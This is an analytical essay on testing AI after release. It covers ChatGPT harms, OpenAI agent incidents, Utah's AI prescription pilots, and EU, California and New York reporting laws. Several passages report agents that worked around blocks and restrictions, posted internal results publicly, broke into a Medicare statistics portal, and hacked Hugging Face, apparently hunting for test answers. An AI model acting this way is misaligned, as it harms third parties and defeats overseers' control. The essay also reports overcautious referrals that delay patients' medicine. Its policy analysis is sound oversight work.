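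In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so these shares amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't measure how much of this distress ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful.

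To find out whether a new version makes people worse, OpenAI would have to compare its users with similar people who still had the old one. If the rate was 0.07% with the old version and doubled with the new one, OpenAI would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. To detect a rise of a tenth, it would need about 2.4 million in each group.

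Even the larger study would give the new version to less than 0.5% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Releasing the update to everyone exposed far more people and left nobody to compare them with. Such a study would need ethical review and a plan for stopping early, but it would at least give OpenAI a way to detect the harm.

Several families have sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, filed their lawsuit in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market in 2024. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. The sycophantic update could not have contributed to his death, because OpenAI released it two weeks later. The lawsuit concerns the earlier versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the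 update.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. By the end of that year, no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or injuries.

Withdrawing a chatbot can also become harder as people grow attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Some of those who protested may have had good reasons for preferring it. But a developer that relies on being able to reverse a release should expect resistance from users who depend on the product, including some it may be harming.

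### A trial among staff

OpenAI exposed far fewer people to a model it described in July 2026, which could work on its own for very long periods. The company gave access to a limited number of staff and monitored what the model did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions and worked around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one case, it posted its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

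OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The tests suited models that work for shorter periods, and a long task gives a model more opportunities to do something its user does not want. Many of the safeguards also checked each action separately, although a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to a result that no user would approve.

OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user. Engineers then reran a small set of tasks where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

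Rerunning those tasks was an easy test, because the engineers already knew about those failures when they designed the safeguards, so it could not show how well the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. Still, the company found serious faults while only a few people were using the model, and fixed at least some of them before giving anyone else access. OpenAI regards the episode as support for iterative deployment. It does support the cautious policy that Brundage defended, but not releasing a model to everyone to find its faults.

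A few people can learn a lot about an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, because each person can give it many tasks. If 100 employees each gave it 30 independent tasks, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a thousand tasks. Employees of an AI company also understand better than most customers that they are using an experimental system, though some may find it hard to refuse their employer. Employees are less useful for studying harms that depend on who the user is. For example, a trial among engineers would reveal little about how a lonely teenager responds to a flattering chatbot.

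Some of the model's effects during the trial also reached people outside the company. OpenAI quickly took down the results that the model had posted, but other people had already seen them and found them useful in their own work. This did no obvious damage, but with another task, the same failure could have released something confidential.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent harmed outsiders. The company's research team had asked it to look into public spending on medicine. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks. It gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and wrote files to the server.

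The portal held statistics, not patient records. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, deleted data or kept access to the portal. Albanese said in September that there was no evidence so far that individuals had been affected, although investigations were continuing. The known harm is the intrusion itself and the work of investigating it and securing the portal.

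The model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Keeping the model from the public therefore protected Australians less than one might expect. An agent with internet access can reach people who have never heard of it, even if only a few employees use it. An unreleased agent may in some respects be more dangerous to outsiders than a released one, if its developer has not yet added the safeguards that customers would get.

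None of these outsiders had agreed to the risk, and the agent's research offered them no benefit to offset it. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by restricting which websites the agent could reach, or by having it work from saved copies of public pages. Either precaution would have made the test less realistic, but a developer can gradually loosen such limits as it learns how an agent behaves, just as it can admit more users over time.

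OpenAI was also slow to find and report the breach. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its security team recorded it. It sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and officials did not notice it until the next day. The government did not inform the prime minister's office until 19 September.

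The breach had already happened when OpenAI published its July report on the long-running model, though it is unclear whether the same model was involved. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. That is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI can detect circumvention, and in the Medicare case detection took up to 54 days.

Another OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with an investigation into the agent, who said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained. OpenAI said it had begun working with Hugging Face immediately and told the public the next day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also conceded that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing such misbehaviour.

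In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases of misbehaving agents, involving financial, medical and government data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened. Publishing the cases lets other developers learn from OpenAI's mistakes, but it comes too late to help the owners of the affected systems, who could have protected themselves sooner if they had known. Australia now plans to make companies report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

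## Medical AI: learning from patients and Utah's prescribing pilots

OpenAI decides for itself how many people will try a new model. A company that wants its AI to treat patients usually needs a regulator's permission, and medicine has long-standing rules for research on people. Those rules predate software that learns from patients while treating them, and ethicists disagree about whether the rules apply to it.

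### Locked and adaptive systems

A locked medical AI system always gives the same result for the same input, so one that looks for tumours will repeat a mistake on the same scan until its maker updates it. An adaptive system keeps changing after doctors start using it, because it trains on the data it gathers from patients. It may learn to avoid the mistake, but it may also pick up a false pattern or lose an ability it used to have, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A locked system can still become less accurate as patients, scanners and treatments change.

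Many products fall somewhere in between. A company may keep its model fixed for months while using patients' records to train the next version.

### Is the learning research?

Some bioethicists argue that an adaptive system's learning is research and that regulators should treat the patients as research subjects. They reason that developers do research when they first train the system, and that training it further on new patients is the same activity. Their most persuasive point is that a patient would usually get the same benefit from a locked copy of the system, one that did not learn from her, so the learning is for the sake of other patients. The argument does not apply to a device that learns only to treat its owner, such as an implant that gets better at predicting one person's seizures.

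These bioethicists also worry about incentives. Each patient's data improve the product, so its maker gains by signing up people who do not need it, especially those with unusual conditions.

If they are right, an ethics board would have to review the system, and patients would normally have to give informed consent. The board could waive consent or accept a spoken agreement when the risk was low. Patients could also refuse, but they would have a real choice only if they could get care from a doctor or a locked copy of the system. Pooling data from many hospitals would be harder to justify, because a model that improves on average can get worse for a minority of patients, who would then be taking risks to produce worse care for people like themselves. One solution is to let a limited number of devices learn, treat that as research, and then give the results to everyone else. This is close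 to the small test that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

The main opposing view is that a health system should learn from all the care it provides. In 2013 the bioethicist Ruth Faden and colleagues proposed that oversight of an activity should depend on the risks and burdens it adds for patients, not on whether it is called research or treatment. They also thought patients had some duty to contribute to this learning, since they all benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients. On this view, an adaptive system that adds almost no risk needs little review.

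Defenders of the research label reply that even a learning health system should review activities that burden patients. They also reject a comparison with quality improvement, in which a hospital makes immediate changes to its own care, because other hospitals often use what an adaptive system learns. Both sides could agree on careful review of a system that might learn something dangerous, so the dispute matters most for low-risk systems. Faden's approach seems better for these systems, because full research review could make a useful tool too expensive. But the duty to contribute is less convincing when a company will own the improvements and charge patients for them.

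### AI devices that change after clearance

The FDA has mostly avoided this dispute by authorising locked systems. A maker normally needs a new review before changing a device significantly, which is slow for software. In 2019 the FDA proposed that makers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. FDORA, the 2022 law that also reformed accelerated approval, gave the FDA the power to approve such plans. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without another review. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

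A plan limits what a maker may change, but someone still has to check whether the changes worked. Critics of the 2019 proposal objected that the FDA said little about monitoring devices in use and that it suggested makers do the monitoring themselves.

Many AI devices also reach patients with little clinical evidence. The FDA clears most of them because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually requires no clinical trial. A 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine* found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

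A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* covered 950 medical AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls were concentrated among products with little or no clinical testing. A recall may only mean a software fix, and a company that never checks its product may miss faults that warrant one. Still, clinical trials might have found some of the faults that led to recalls before patients depended on the devices.

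Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, considers the lack of proof that medical AI tools work a bigger obstacle than policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Several US states hope to get that proof from sandboxes, programmes that suspend some rules so that companies can test products under supervision.

### Utah's waiver for AI prescriptions

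Utah's AI office can agree with a licensing agency to set aside a state rule for one company and one product. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence that helps the state decide whether to change the rule.

That sounds much like research as the Belmont Report defines it. The office says that clinicians and members of the medical licensing board review each clinical proposal, and that outside evaluators will check new ones, but it does not list a research ethics board. However, its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, include a clinical trial framework among the long-term options for regulating medical AI.

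Utah signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025, with Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions without enforcement action for unlicensed practice. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including contraceptives, blood thinners and drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

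A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

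In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good answer for current patients, but the board was worried about an AI authorising renewals on its own, which was the purpose of the later phases. The board, which has only an advisory role, had learned about the pilot after it began. The AI office has since set up a working group with the board.

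### Doctronic's first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first results, from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

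The 97% figure overstates the system's performance because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. If they had also reviewed the renewals the first doctors approved and questioned 5% of them, another 4.5% of the AI's recommendations would have been in doubt. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer comparison. The state has also begun an independent evaluation.

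But agreement is a surrogate endpoint for patients' health. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss a problem it hadn't asked about. Drug Topics (2026) quotes an objection that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The AI and two doctors could therefore approve a renewal that a blood pressure reading would have ruled out.

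The AI also referred some cases to doctors for clinical reasons, and the doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. The state calls overcaution good in its slides. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Overcaution can harm patients, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for a doctor has a higher risk of stroke. But tuning the system to approve more would make the earlier results less informative, because the doctors reviewed a more cautious version.

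Doctronic makes a reasonable case that patients will benefit. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and people who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. People who cannot get an appointment may gain a great deal, but those whose own doctors renew prescriptions promptly gain little. The agreement's benchmarks measure things such as speed, satisfaction and whether doctors agree with the AI. None compares Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way, so the results cannot show whether the AI improved anyone's health.

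### Nolla's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. They upload photographs of their faces, and the AI recommends a treatment. It can prescribe only drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

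Both pilots reduce human review in stages.

| Review | Doctronic's original plan | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctor checks a sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage will cover roughly 500 further patients. The AI office says two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and it describes monthly audits of at least 10% in the final stage. It says that to advance, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", such as a pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. By that standard, 100 patients might not be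 enough to leave the first stage.

### What a clean record would prove

By the rule of three, if no serious error is found among 100 patients, the true rate could still be almost 3%. If none is found among 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. An AI that made a serious error in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of making none in the first 500.

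The agreement requirement is looser. If doctors disagreed with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Many disagreements about acne creams are harmless, so the separate rule about hard stops is useful.

The first stage is well designed because a doctor can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient, so the state can learn about the AI while exposing patients to little additional risk. In the second stage, a patient may already be taking the wrong drug when the doctor discovers the error.

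Fadul says that Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If those cases contained no serious errors, the limit would fall to about 0.03%, but only for patients and photographs like those in the tests. Patients who photograph themselves in poor light may be harder to diagnose.

These thresholds seem reasonable for mild acne. Most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and the patient could stop using the cream. At an error rate of 0.6%, 60 of every 10,000 patients would have a serious error in their care, such as the AI missing a pregnancy or mistaking another disease for acne. Round-the-clock access to doctors and Nolla's weekly check-ins should limit the harm. The benefits are modest too, since people with mild acne can buy other treatments without a prescription.

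### Riskier drugs

The same thresholds would be much too low for blood thinners, where a wrong decision can cause a stroke or fatal bleeding. To show that serious errors affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, doctors would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error. They would also have to follow the patients afterward, because bleeding may begin weeks after a renewal that looked reasonable.

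Doctronic's original threshold also would have provided little evidence about each drug. At one renewal per patient, the first 250 patients would have averaged little more than one renewal for each of the 192 entries on the list, with probably none for some of the rarer drugs. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. This is an improvement, but a group with no errors in 250 prescriptions could still have a true error rate as high as 1.2%. If the state uses the classes in Doctronic's list, low-dose aspirin is in the same group as much stronger blood thinners and could make up most of that group's 250 prescriptions.

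The state also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. Flecainide is a classic example of how a surrogate endpoint can mislead. It suppressed abnormal heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks, but a trial in the 1980s found that those who took it were more likely to die.

Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they would also like to prescribe drugs such as antibiotics if the system proves safe. Overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which can harm people who never used the service. A doctor who checks only whether each prescription suits the patient will not detect this harm. Fadul hopes to extend treatment to acne patients as young as 13, who would need a parent to consent for them.

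TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that another company, Legion Health, already has permission to renew some psychiatric drugs. Its chatbot must refer higher-risk cases to a human, but a patient whose depression is returning may not recognise it or may not want to tell a chatbot.

### What patients are told and who pays for harm

Before handling a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that she is dealing with AI, how it will use and share her data, and where she can complain. She must acknowledge this and consent to take part, and she can ask for a human doctor at any point. This is much better than relying on terms of service. But the agreement's list of disclosures omits how often doctors have disagreed with the AI and whether a doctor will check her prescription before she takes the drug.

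Doctronic also proposed using clinical outcomes to train its AI. The bioethicists' argument would apply to that training even if the company updated the model only occasionally. A patient could reasonably want her prescription renewed without contributing data to the next version, and the agreement does not clearly give her that choice.

Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm and from selling patients' data. An injured patient would still have to show that the AI's decision caused the injury, which is difficult when a drug sometimes causes the same harm even if a doctor prescribes it correctly.

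It is less clear whether the prescribing doctor could face professional discipline. The AI office says that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that doctors' licensing standards are "untouched". But in its agreement with Doctronic, the state promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The doctor's name may therefore reassure patients more than it should.

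Utah publishes its agreements and gives the legislature an annual report. Companies send the state monthly figures, including complaints and how often doctors agreed with the AI. Anyone can request unpublished records, but a patient choosing a service is unlikely to.

### Stopping a pilot

The AI office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. For Nolla, a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure triggers an immediate pause, and the company must report it within 24 hours. Doctors then go back to approving every prescription, so patients can continue their treatment while the company investigates. This makes the release unusually easy to reverse. Reversing it would be harder if the service had grown to the tens of thousands of patients that Doctronic's founders thought possible in the first year, since the company might not have enough doctors to take over.

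A pause also depends on someone noticing the harm. Doctronic only has to report bad outcomes it learns of, and a patient whose prescription it renewed may go to hospital with internal bleeding and never tell the company.

Sampling can miss problems too, particularly after an update. Suppose a company issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and a new version of its AI makes a serious error in ten of them. A doctor who checks a random 10% has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. The company could reduce this risk by returning to full review after every significant update.

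In November 2026 the AI office published a draft law on clinical AI and asked for comments, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. By that definition, Nolla's patients will have no meaningful review once the first stage ends, even while doctors still check every decision after it reaches the patient.

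## Follow-up duties for AI: what the law and company promises require

Utah decided in advance how many prescriptions doctors would check before a company could move to the next stage. Most AI products reach the public without such a test. Developers now have legal duties that continue after release in the European Union and several US states, and they have also made promises of their own. The confirmatory trial that a drug company must run after accelerated approval is a good standard for judging both.

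### The parts of a confirmatory duty

In a confirmatory trial, the company makes a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that a drug prolongs life. Before it has any results, it chooses the outcome that will test the claim, so it cannot pick a flattering one later. It compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, and it has a deadline. A regulator independently reviews the results and can withdraw the drug's approval if the claim fails.

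An AI developer could do the same. Suppose it claims that a new agent is no more likely than the old one to falsely report that a task is finished. It could randomly assign users to the two agents for a month, have outside reviewers check a sample of tasks, and agree to restore the old agent if false reports clearly increased. If the old agent's rate was 2%, reviewers would need about 3,800 tasks from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. A popular agent may handle that many tasks in minutes, while a drug company can take years to recruit that many patients.

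Most AI laws rely on incident reports instead. Like NHTSA's crash data, these reports don't show how common a harm is unless someone also counts how often the product is used. They can't show whether a product helps its users either.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants. Article 72 will require providers of these systems to monitor them after sale. According to the law firm CMS, a provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This is the closest the Act comes to a confirmatory trial. But the provider does the monitoring itself, and it has to show that the system complies with the Act, not that people are better off with it.

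Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, 10 if it may have caused a death, and two if it is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. *Article 73* requires a provider to report sooner if it establishes that the AI caused or probably caused the incident. People may never suspect such a link when hiring software unfairly rejects applicants who don't learn why, though they will suspect it quickly when a machine injures someone.

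Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, according to a guide to *Article 72*. Until the rules apply, people who use these systems or are assessed by them must rely on other laws and on whatever monitoring providers choose to do.

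The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are already in force. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the office can restrict access to a model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), so it does not have to rely on the developer's own account.

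The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received these requests, which are a step before any formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about agents that broke into outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The office appears not to have fined anyone by early December.

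*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. It also reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be the contact point for enforcement. Those national bodies will have to police most high-risk systems.

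### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI (the most powerful models) to publish a safety framework. They must review it every year and update it within 30 days of any material change, according to National Law Review. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue (Morrison Foerster (2025)).

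SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, but the developer still decides what to promise. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, so the law may discourage precision. It also has no systematic way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

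In an early complaint, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its framework. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no penalty appears to have followed.

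The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer counts as large if it takes in more than $500 million a year, so even the smallest takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' turnover. A company could commit several violations, but a single $1 million penalty would rarely exceed the profit from releasing a popular model a week early.

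Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary, which will be anonymised and aggregated (McGuireWoods, 2025). Officials may learn from the summary, but customers choosing between two agents will not be able to use it to find out which one caused an incident.

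California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack, and the models broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. The rule was meant to encourage testing, but it did not cover a case in which testing harmed a bystander.

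OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had not supported the law until after the governor signed it. The state does not appear to have made the change. A 15-day deadline that covered such cases would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach at least two weeks sooner than it did.

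California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the attack, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. He can draw on an agreement that OpenAI signed with his office when the company restructured in 2025, which required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Few other developers have signed such an agreement, so this is not a general substitute for a reporting duty.

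New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 gave it the same $500 million threshold as California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, according to Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, which could fill some of the law's gaps.

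Both states also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

| Part of the duty | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most advanced models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
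| Claim | System still complies with the Act | Developer has assessed and reduced serious risks | Developer follows its own framework |
| Outcome chosen in advance | Provider's monitoring plan | Mostly the developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| Comparison | None | None | None |
| Deadline | For incident reports | For incident reports | For incident reports |
| Independent reader | National authorities | AI Office and outside experts | No routine check in California; new office in New York |
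| Consequence | Fines or withdrawal, once the rules apply | Fines up to 3% of turnover, or restricted access | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

The lack of a comparison matters most to first users, because nobody can estimate their net risk without one.

California may soon require more outside checks on AI developers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new law that lets the state accredit auditors, although developers need not hire them. In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to draft recommendations on compulsory verification, including auditors based inside the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules, but also calls for more evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. Attorney General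 Bonta and a state senator have gone further by introducing a bill to slow AI development with what *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026) calls "speed limits".

### What developers promised

In their safety frameworks, developers set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes several commitments that OpenAI weakened or dropped. This table lists those commitments alongside two other promises.

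| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would not release a model above "medium" risk | Revised in 2025: it may release "high" risk models with safeguards |
| OpenAI would test models for their power to persuade or manipulate | Dropped in 2025 in favour of usage rules and monitoring after release |
| OpenAI would safety-test fine-tuned models | No longer required, according to a former OpenAI safety researcher |
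| OpenAI would let behavioural problems block a launch | Kept in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would pause development near certain danger levels | Weakened or abandoned, according to the Future of Life Institute |

A revision does not always weaken safety. One researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. If so, monitoring real use might reveal more. But that means learning from the first users instead of in the laboratory, and OpenAI did not commit to a study with a comparison group or a deadline.

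OpenAI also wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the new framework evidence of a race to the bottom.

The clause makes some sense for deliberate misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model. That reasoning does not apply to accidents. If OpenAI's agent sometimes deletes users' files, a rival's agent with the same fault does not protect OpenAI's customers, and each new customer adds to the total harm. Weaker safeguards would also expose people who had chosen OpenAI because it was more careful.

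Outside groups can catch some broken promises. The Future of Life Institute grades nine leading AI companies twice a year, and KQED reports its finding about the promises to pause. These groups can compare one version of a policy with the next, but they usually cannot see whether a company ran the tests it describes. Goldman and Kahn note that companies have published safety reports months late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

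### Approval before release

Some people want a regulator to approve AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, complains that people have compared AI regulation to the FDA through "vague metaphors". The FDA inspects most foods without approving them, but it requires companies to test drugs experimentally and can reject a drug based on the evidence.

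Such a system needs an identifiable product and a company that the regulator can hold responsible. The regulator must also be able to see what the company is developing and the results of its experiments. Most important, Carpenter argues, the system needs a list of harms that people can count. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, can measure the damage, and have decades of data on how often it happens. Medicine took a century or more to reach that point.

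AI meets these conditions poorly. A customer can cheaply adapt a model, and it is unclear whether the result is a new product that needs its own approval. Another company may deploy the model in ways its developer never tested. Nobody has a settled list of the catastrophes an advanced model might cause, let alone their probabilities. Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems generate scenarios of harms that have not happened yet, much as armies run war games. He warns regulators against imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined a terrible outcome.

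His objections apply most strongly to catastrophic risk. Regulators could start with harms that can be counted, such as false reports by agents, harmful medical advice and unauthorised access to other people's systems. Carpenter does not reject approval for AI, and thinks governments could begin with registration and incident reports, then use what they learn to decide whether to go further. The FDA developed in a similar way. From 1906 the US government could remove bad drugs from sale, but it did not review new drugs before sale until 1938.

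Approval also creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Carpenter raises this as an open question without analysing it, but his conditions suggest why the risk could be serious for AI. Approval is easier to run when a few large companies dominate an industry, and those companies would then employ many of the people qualified to check their work. Two writers of *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs, one to Anthropic and the other to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how much regulators and developers draw on the same small group of experts, though they are not evidence of wrongdoing.

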